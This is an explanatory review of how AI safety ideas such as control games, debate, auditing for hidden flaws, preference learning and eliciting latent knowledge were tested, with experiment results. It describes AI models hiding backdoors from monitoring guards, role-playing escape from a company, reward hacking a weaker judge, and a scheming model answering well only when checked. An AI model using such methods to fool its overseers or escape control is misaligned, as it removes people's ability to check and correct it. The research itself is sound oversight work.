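| Backdoor Code | A Houdini hides a flaw in a program and a Guard inspects it | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster |
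| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level |

The code game follows Redwood's control experiment and also uses APPS problems. Stronger Houdinis scored higher because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. Without separate records of whether each backdoor worked and whether it was spotted, the higher scores would have looked like greater skill at deception.

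The common score also let Engels and colleagues estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, which nobody had observed. In such a chain, which some researchers hope to build, a trusted AI oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time all succeed only about 51 per cent of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames.

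The estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply, because they rely on straight lines fitted to a limited set of models and on a public ranking that may partly reflect which answers people like. The large differences between games are more useful, since they suggest that no single game can represent oversight in general.

Of the four games, Wargames is the most relevant to why control could be tested early, because it has no correct answer to check against. In Backdoor Code, a computer can check whether the flaw works. In Wargames, each side submits a list of actions, and another language model, the Narrator, makes up what happens next. After five rounds, the Narrator decides whether the AI has escaped. Engels and colleagues ran 50 games for each pair of models, leaving out one model that refused to play. Defining the test as a game was therefore enough to let them run and score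 it, even without ground truth.

It is much less clear that the score was informative. More capable Houdinis didn't win more often, even after the researchers told the Narrator to be strict. Perhaps greater ability doesn't help an AI escape, or perhaps the Narrator judged plans poorly. Engels and colleagues note that the models used similar strategies, which may explain the result. They also note that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

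## Debate and auditing, two games that waited years for a full test

Debate and auditing waited longer for a full test than AI control did, so putting a safety idea in the form of a game isn't enough to get it tested quickly. Both had players, rules and a way to decide the winner years before Redwood's paper. In debate, which dates from 2018, two AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can supervise them. In the auditing game, one researcher hides a flaw in an AI model and another tries to find it. Researchers had already played it with image-recognition networks by 2021, when a proposal for language models appeared.

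### The rules of debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors can't answer. The simplest version of their game has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
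4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a vacation. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought about passports but can follow each step. The debate stays short because Alice and Bob pursue a single disagreement until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle, rather than listing everything relevant about the two places.

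The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that's true, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and a system that practises against a copy of itself for long enough should become honest. After training, people could read its first answer and skip the debate.

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealized version of debate, in which the debaters play perfectly and the judge is a computer program with limited time. The program could solve only fairly easy problems alone, but by judging debates it could correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, a huge class containing everything a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

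Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but a judge checking that directly would have to test every number. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is false. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about one number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

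The theorem doesn't cover human judges, who make mistakes and tend to favour arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues wrote that experiments were needed to find out whether debate works with people and real AI systems.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

They ran one such experiment themselves, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognize a digit from a few of its pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater named the right digit, the liar named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. The judge then decided which digit fitted the revealed pixels better. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the liar could only try to mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won on an image only if it could beat all nine possible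 lies.

In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The results show how often the judge got the digit right:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

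Random pixels are a fairly weak comparison, because in a debate half the pixels come from a player who is trying to help the judge. But the liar chose the other half, and the judge still did much better than with random pixels. The exact rules also matter a lot. The large difference between the last two columns shows that a liar who has to commit to one story is much easier to beat.

This experiment appeared in the same paper as the proposal, so debate's lag was zero, the same as control's. But the stand-in test was much further from the real use than GPT-4's coding problems were. The digit debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. They didn't use language, and nobody had trained them to debate.

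### Debates between people

Irving and colleagues used images because language models couldn't yet hold a debate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the models of the time, before GPT-2, were too weak to try. But people could play immediately, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the idea, came with a website where anyone could try a version of the game. Two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and tried to convince a judge, who couldn't see it, which animal it showed. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. Irving and colleagues played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal experiments for later.

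OpenAI ran more serious debates between people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes using questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

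The early debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In theory, the honest debater can always steer the argument to the flaw in the dishonest debater's case, but dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or changed what they claimed to have meant. The researchers added rules to prevent this. For example, a debater could question an earlier "copy" of the opponent, played by a teammate who didn't know what the opponent had said since, and show the judge any contradictions.

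The new rules seemed to help, but they left a harder problem. A dishonest debater can present an argument so large that the honest debater knows it must contain a mistake but can't find it. Under the rules, the judge then has to accept the argument. Two years after the digit experiment, people could play the game, but the researchers were still rewriting its rules because play kept exposing new ways for the dishonest side to win.

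### Debates about stories the judge can't read

The next experiments used reading comprehension. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers about stories of around 5,000 words. The judges had only 90 seconds with each story. Excerpts the writers picked made the judges more accurate, but the arguments didn't.

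Each writer had argued without seeing the other's case, so this was hardly a debate. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2 per cent. The difference was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

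The first clear gain came in November 2023. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited skilled debaters for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says they hired half of New York University's debate team. The only parts of the story the judges could see were short quotations that the debaters chose. The judges could ask questions and decide when to stop.

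Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, report that Michael and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2022 results to longer debates, the judges' questions and the judges' inability to read the story.

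The experiment also had a carefully designed score. A judge finished by giving a probability p for the right answer, after choosing t times to continue the debate, and received

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who continued twice scored about −0.42 with 80 per cent on the right answer and about −2.42 with 80 per cent on the wrong one. Judges therefore did best by reporting their true beliefs and stopping when another round was unlikely to change them.

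When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, judges did no better with debate than with an adviser. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they hadn't found the right instructions for it.

Three months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got language models to do it. They used stories of the same kind and had their best debater, GPT-4-Turbo, write 16 versions of each argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. The judges, who couldn't read the stories, were right this often:

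| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when advisers were. This is some of the best evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute, at least when somebody is there to refute them. But the debates were about texts the judges couldn't see, and the judges could trust that the quotations were real. Some of the gain may have come from debaters finding the relevant passage, which wouldn't help a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

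Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this by having weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat a single adviser on every set, but this was an easy comparison because the adviser was wrong half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other questions, it helped slightly or not at all.

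Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic, partly because they hadn't tested debate as Irving and colleagues had proposed it, as a way to train models. The original claim was about what debaters do after long practice, but most experiments had told existing models to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael came closer to that proposal in September 2024, when they trained models to win debates about stories the judges couldn't see and found that judges became more accurate. However, they still told each debater which answer to defend, so training could make a model better at arguing but not at choosing the right answer.

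### Training a model by debate

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve problems by debating its solutions in front of a weaker judge. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, is about reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. This becomes a problem when one AI marks another's work, especially if the marker is less capable.

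They used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticized it. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It read the problem, the solution and the criticism, and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest:

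Alice's reward = r, Bob's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards added up to 1, apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, because debate is supposed to work when nobody has an answer key.

For comparison, they trained the model with the same judge but no critic, and also with the true answers as its reward. The best accuracy on problems kept out of training was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the true answers. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap:

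(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

A gain of two percentage points is modest, but the difference after the peak matters more. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the judge continued to tell right answers from wrong ones. Developers without an answer key couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so they would need a method whose accuracy holds up when they train past that point.

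In early runs with no limit on length, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but stopped Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

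Other changes to the rules mattered too. Debate did no better than training without a critic when the researchers allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice. Bob's instructions made little difference. Whether the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice, Bob attacked after training, because only attacking was rewarded. They also told Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode that instruction too. This was a mild test, since a model that follows a bad instruction may be much easier to correct than one with bad aims of its own.

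This was the closest test yet of the 2018 proposal, and it came more than eight years later. Its mathematics problems were still a stand-in, because they have definite answers. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues wanted to study looser kinds of reasoning, and chose not to focus on formal mathematics because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their result carries over to questions that need this looser reasoning.

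### When a debate helps the judge

Another 2026 paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), helps explain why results had varied so much. One model proposed a solution, another decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only the proposer.

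Elasky and colleagues chose a score that judges couldn't easily raise without checking the solutions. If 70 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70 per cent of the time. They scored judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, which would give that judge only about 41 out of 100.

Debate raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Neither was true in the other two pairings. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability might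 explain the pattern equally well. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study of judges who start out with mistaken beliefs. The debates covered little-known topics in science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

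Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser brought no improvement. That is a substantial correction, but 57.6 per cent isn't far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related point that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

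Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could have been due to chance. Both started with much less room to improve than the human judges. Even so, the results raise doubts about plans to replace human judges with cheaper models, as Kenton and colleagues did in training.

### The auditing game

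The second game, auditing, came from people who study the inner workings of neural networks. A team at OpenAI played it with image-recognition networks. One researcher altered a network, for example to make it label pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another had to look inside the network and work out what had changed, without seeing the pictures it got wrong.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, proposed a version for language models in *Automating Auditing* (August 2021), which began as a research proposal for Redwood, which was then new. The game has three human players. The judge writes down how the model should behave. The attacker secretly changes a model so that it breaks this specification, and tries to do as much damage as possible without the auditor noticing. The auditor examines the altered model, without access to the original or to the data used to change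 it, and describes what is wrong. The judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains a model only on media from one side of politics, which makes its answers biased. The auditor tries some simple prompts, notices that the model talks about politics too often, and reports that someone has made it more political. The report is correct but misses the bias, so the judge gives it a medium-low score.

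Some rules were still open, including the limits on the auditor, which Hubinger called a very tricky question. An auditor who can test the model on any text might find the flaw without understanding how the model works, which would defeat the purpose. But a heavily restricted auditor might behave in ways that no real auditor would. Hubinger suggested starting with few restrictions and adding more if attackers couldn't hide anything. The longer-term aim was to train an AI to do the auditor's job.

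LessWrong's *AI Auditing* index lists a report from 13 March 2025 on auditing language models for hidden objectives and another from 9 December 2025 on auditing games for models that hide their abilities. If the March report was the first of its kind, it came about three years and seven months after Hubinger's proposal.

### What each game lacked

Debate waited years for a full test because models weren't capable enough to play it. Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate with GPT-4 in November 2023, Redwood published its control experiment with GPT-4 in December, and Khan and colleagues got debate to work with GPT-4-Turbo in February 2024. Debate between models therefore became testable at about the same time as control, which suggests that control was tested so soon after it was proposed largely because of when Redwood had the idea.

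People could have debated in place of AI models in 2018, and when OpenAI tried this a year later, the honest side didn't win reliably. Debates are also hard to score, because the judge's verdict shows who was more persuasive, which may not be who was right. Researchers need an answer key to check the verdict, as the red team provides in a control evaluation, but debate is meant to work without one. They have therefore tested it on questions that they can answer and the judge can't, either by hiding a text from the judge or by using a weak judge. Both methods leave some doubt about whether the results apply to the real problem.

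Irving and colleagues, who invented debate, also made a more demanding claim. They predicted how debaters would behave after training had taught them to play well, whereas a control evaluation measures how well certain safeguards work against a certain model today. Testing their prediction fairly requires training a capable model, which is expensive, and keeping the game balanced while both sides improve.

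The auditing game had fewer of these problems. The attacker knows what the flaw is, so there is a known answer to check the auditor against, as in a control evaluation. The players were people, and language models good enough to tamper with already existed. Hubinger suggested GPT-J, a freely available model, as a starting point for the automated auditor. Perhaps the tools for looking inside language models were still too poor to make a good contest, or the open rules discouraged people. The simplest explanation is that few people tried. Hubinger wrote that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and invited anyone to try the game.

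Redwood was well placed to accept. Shlegeris, who later helped launch AI control, had commented on Hubinger's proposal, so by August 2021 he was aware of a safety game with an attacker, a defender and a known correct answer. Redwood spent most of the next two years on adversarial training and interpretability instead.

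## Ideas that were tested quickly without an adversary

A safety idea can be tested quickly without anyone playing an attacker. Learning from human preferences (2017) and weak-to-strong generalization (2023) each appeared with their first experiments, as AI control did, and neither involves one side trying to beat another. Sandwiching and eliciting latent knowledge also have no opponent, but they were first tested one to two years after they were proposed, so the lack of an opponent doesn't explain much either.

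### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. This works well in video games, where the score can serve as the reward. But for a task like scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write an exact formula for success, and a system trained on a rough one may score highly without doing what people wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a person who compares short video clips. Three things happen at the same time:

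1. The system practises the task and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

The reward predictor gives each moment of behaviour a number. Adding these up over a clip gives a total, R, and the two totals predict which clip the person will choose:

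Pr(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives clip 1 a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the figure to about 71 per cent. If people keep choosing clip 2, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Elo scores for chess players work in much the same way.

The researchers tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with known scores. They hid the score from the system and used it only to evaluate the results. With 700 human comparisons per robot task, the system did nearly as well as one trained on the real score.

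The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of system trained on the score. A system that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

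Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labels for one Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

The method is meant for tasks that have no score, and the researchers tried some of those too. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. Even without a score, anybody watching the video could see whether the robot had done a backflip.

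The lag between proposal and test is zero only if the 2017 paper counts as the first statement of the idea. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach that work from 2012 had tried on much simpler problems, and they cite experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009. Their contribution was to make it work at a larger scale. By 2017 there were learning algorithms that could handle Atari games, and comparing clips took people little enough time that training these algorithms with human feedback was practical. This suggests that the timing depended on capable systems, since the idea was already several years old.

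Preference learning can be described as a game, but only a cooperative one, in which a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward. Even so, the experiments exposed a weakness that a red team might look for. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward predictor had captured only part of what people wanted, and training had pushed the system towards that part. Optimizing a flawed score tends to reveal its flaws even if nobody is attacking it.

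Researchers are still refining the method. *SP3O* (2026), for example, learns from comparisons between segments of behaviour without a separate reward predictor.

### Sandwiching

Preference learning relies on people being able to tell which behaviour is better. In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who later prompted the conversation that led to control, proposed a way to study what happens when they can't. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested working with models that already outperform some people at particular tasks.

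In a sandwiching experiment, the model is better at a task than the non-experts and worse than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts think they have succeeded, the experts check the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training would have to make a language model give only sound medical advice. The model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated and false claims.

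Twenty months after Cotra's post, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) called the proposal "as-yet-untested" and reported an experiment on a simplified version of it. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

One group of five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that run from school to professional level. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a collection about long stories like those in the debate experiments. They had five minutes per question, while the model had the full text. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The scores show the percentage of correct answers:

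| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| The model, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored much higher than either the model alone or they themselves did unaided. The figures leave out one participant from each group who scored far higher alone than the others (84 per cent on the exam questions and 89 per cent on the stories). Bowman and colleagues had a good reason for this, since someone who outperforms the model isn't a non-expert, but they acknowledge that it makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

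Participants were also too confident. When the combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. People sometimes accepted plausible but false claims even from an assistant trained to be helpful. Bowman and colleagues point out that debate would be a harder and more realistic test, because a debater on the wrong side has an incentive to mislead the judge. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants never had to decide whether their method was reliable enough to use, which is one of the main difficulties in Cotra's proposal.

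A lack of suitable models may partly explain the 20-month wait. Bowman and colleagues say it wasn't clear beforehand that suitable tasks and models existed, and the papers describing their assistant and the story questions both date from 2022. But MMLU dates from 2020, and the experiment needed only ten participants, so a cruder version was probably possible in 2021.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

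In December 2023, the same month as the control paper, a team at OpenAI published an experiment on the oversight problem that needed no human participants. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a weak AI model supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They thought most earlier work had either tackled that problem with theory and toy examples or studied people supervising ordinary models, which avoids the difficulty of supervising a more capable AI. They wanted an experiment that included this difficulty and that they could repeat quickly.

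Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it can do with perfect supervision.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (large model with correct answers − weak supervisor)

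Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the large model gets 90 per cent with perfect supervision, and the student gets 75 per cent. The student recovers (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap between the other two scores. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover nothing. The hope is that the large model can already do the task because of its earlier training, so the labels only need to show which task people want done.

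Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor, the strongest student typically recovered about 25 per cent. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where those answers contradicted the labels. In the example above, a student that recovered 80 per cent of the gap would get 84 per cent of the questions right.

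Chess puzzles gave more mixed results. Students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, but they did better when the researchers used a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one.

The approach worked worst on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, which would mean 63 per cent in the example. Of the tasks tested, this one most resembled what companies do to align their models. The reward predictor in the 2017 experiments did this job, and Burns and colleagues describe learning from human feedback as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT.

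Longer training could also make a student worse. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap between the two models in reward modelling, but, as with debate training, nobody can find the peak without the correct answers.

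The experiment was easy to repeat because it could be run with any pair of stronger and weaker models and any task with known answers. But its results may be too optimistic. The large models were trained on text written by people who could already do these tasks, so the relevant knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. Imitating human supervisors may also be much easier for a superhuman AI than imitating small models was for the large ones.

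No student in the experiment had a known aim of its own, so a PGR of 100 per cent would show that a model can learn well from a poor teacher, but not what it does when it has a reason to deceive that teacher. A scheming AI could give good answers whenever it expected somebody to check.

Later work has explained parts of the effect and narrowed the gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and traces the main problems to the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor has to handle new examples well and be right about as often as its stated confidence implies, and the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a study of how to choose weak supervisors, cites several other theoretical papers from 2025, including one that proves students can outperform their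 supervisors even in random feature networks, which are far simpler than language models.

*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained by weak teachers had persistently fallen short of models trained on correct answers, and reports nearly closing the gap by learning when to trust the teacher. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies the approach to biology, selecting the most useful examples from data with unreliable labels to train a model that scores reasoning steps.

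Weak-to-strong generalization got a quick first test but did not become a large field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimated that 2 to 20 full-time researchers were working on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that more than 500 were doing the routine work of adjusting models by optimizing their outputs, which includes preference learning.

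### Eliciting latent knowledge

In weak-to-strong experiments the researchers know the correct answers and keep them from the student. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center asked what to do when the AI knows something important that no person knows, a problem called ELK for short.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show under various plans, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans might involve tampering with the camera, so that the video shows a diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering. ELK is the problem of training the AI to answer honestly when somebody asks whether the diamond is still there.

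The obvious approach, training the AI on easy cases where people know the answer, may not keep it honest on hard ones, because two very different ways of answering would do equally well in training. The AI could become a "direct translator", which reports what it knows, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers when people are right, as they are on every training question, and differ only in the cases people can't check.

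ELK was harder to test than the other ideas partly because Christiano, Cotra and Xu had no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. They listed informal signs of knowledge and left the final decision to human judgement. Without a clear measure of success, the report was arguably not specific enough for its publication to count as the start of a lag between proposal and test.

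Christiano, Cotra and Xu also wanted a method that would work in the worst case, however an AI thinks. Experiments can't show that a method does this, just as playing the cipher game can't show that a cipher is secure, so they used arguments on paper. They said models were too weak for useful tests of some of these problems, and that they could examine many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take.

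These arguments did take the form of a contest between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a plausible situation in which it would produce a dishonest AI. The builder can reply that the situation is implausible or propose something new. People could take part immediately, and many did, because the Alignment Research Center soon offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that survived every known counterexample. But no AI model took part, and the only score was the judges' opinion. The center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* warned entrants that the rules weren't fully precise.

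One method the builder proposes looks a lot like a red-team exercise. A person operates the vault and tries to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what really happened, so they can provide correct labels even when the watchers are wrong. Control evaluations get part of their ground truth in the same way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu rejected the method as a full solution because the operator can label only what they understand. An AI trained on those labels might learn to report whatever the best-informed person could work out, and still fail to report tampering that no person would understand.

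The first experiment related to ELK may be *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), published a year after the report. It looked inside language models for signs of what they take to be true, without using correct answers. The method relied on consistency, since a statement and its opposite can't both be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a later paper from Google DeepMind, proved that features unrelated to knowledge can be consistent in the same way. In its experiments, such methods sometimes found a different prominent feature instead. Without a definition of knowledge, it wasn't clear that the 2022 experiment had measured it.

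A closer stand-in came from Redwood in August 2023, 20 months after the report. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a list, and then a "robber" and a "protector" make changes. Three measurements are meant to show whether the diamond is still there, but in some programs all three are positive even though it is gone.

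The researchers trained detectors on the measurements without revealing whether the list still contained a diamond at the end. They scored each detector by how often it rated a program with a real diamond above one with false measurements. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Their techniques beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

Roger and colleagues made part of ELK testable by choosing a fact a computer could check. They wrote the misleading cases themselves, so they didn't need an adversary. The control experiment followed four months later.

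In other stand-in tests, researchers have planted the knowledge in advance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models that give wrong answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple tools could recover the right answers from inside those models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep a secret word and found several ways to recover it. Researchers can mark these tests because they already know the answers, whereas the original problem is about knowledge that people don't have.

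### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these four ideas with control, debate and auditing. A test is near the intended use if it involves the kind of system or task the idea is for, which is a matter of judgement. For control, Arb Research lists a 2025 test of sabotage and monitoring with AI agents, which is closer to real work than short coding puzzles. The table uses "no clear case" rather than "never" because companies may have run unpublished tests.

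| Idea | Date stated | First stand-in test | First test near the intended use | Defined as a contest? | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | June 2017 (simpler forms by 2012) | June 2017 | June 2017, with backflips | No | Hidden game and task scores |
| Debate | May 2018 | May 2018 | August 2026 | Yes | Known digits, later known answers |
| Sandwiching | March 2021 | November 2022 | No clear case | No | Answer keys in place of experts |
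| Auditing language models | August 2021 | By August 2021, on image networks | March 2025 | Yes | The attacker knows the flaw |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | December 2021 | December 2022 or August 2023 | No clear case | Only on paper | Facts known in advance |
| Control | December 2023 | December 2023 | By 2025, with agents | Yes | Program tests, and the red team knows its backdoors |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | December 2023 | December 2023 | No clear case | No | Correct answers kept from the student |

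Setting an idea up as a game makes little visible difference to how soon it was first tested. If the lag for auditing is measured from its proposal for language models to its first test on one, two of the three games and two of the other four ideas had a lag of zero. If the earlier work on image networks counts, all three games were tested quickly. The way auditing is classified therefore changes the result from almost no pattern to a fairly strong one.

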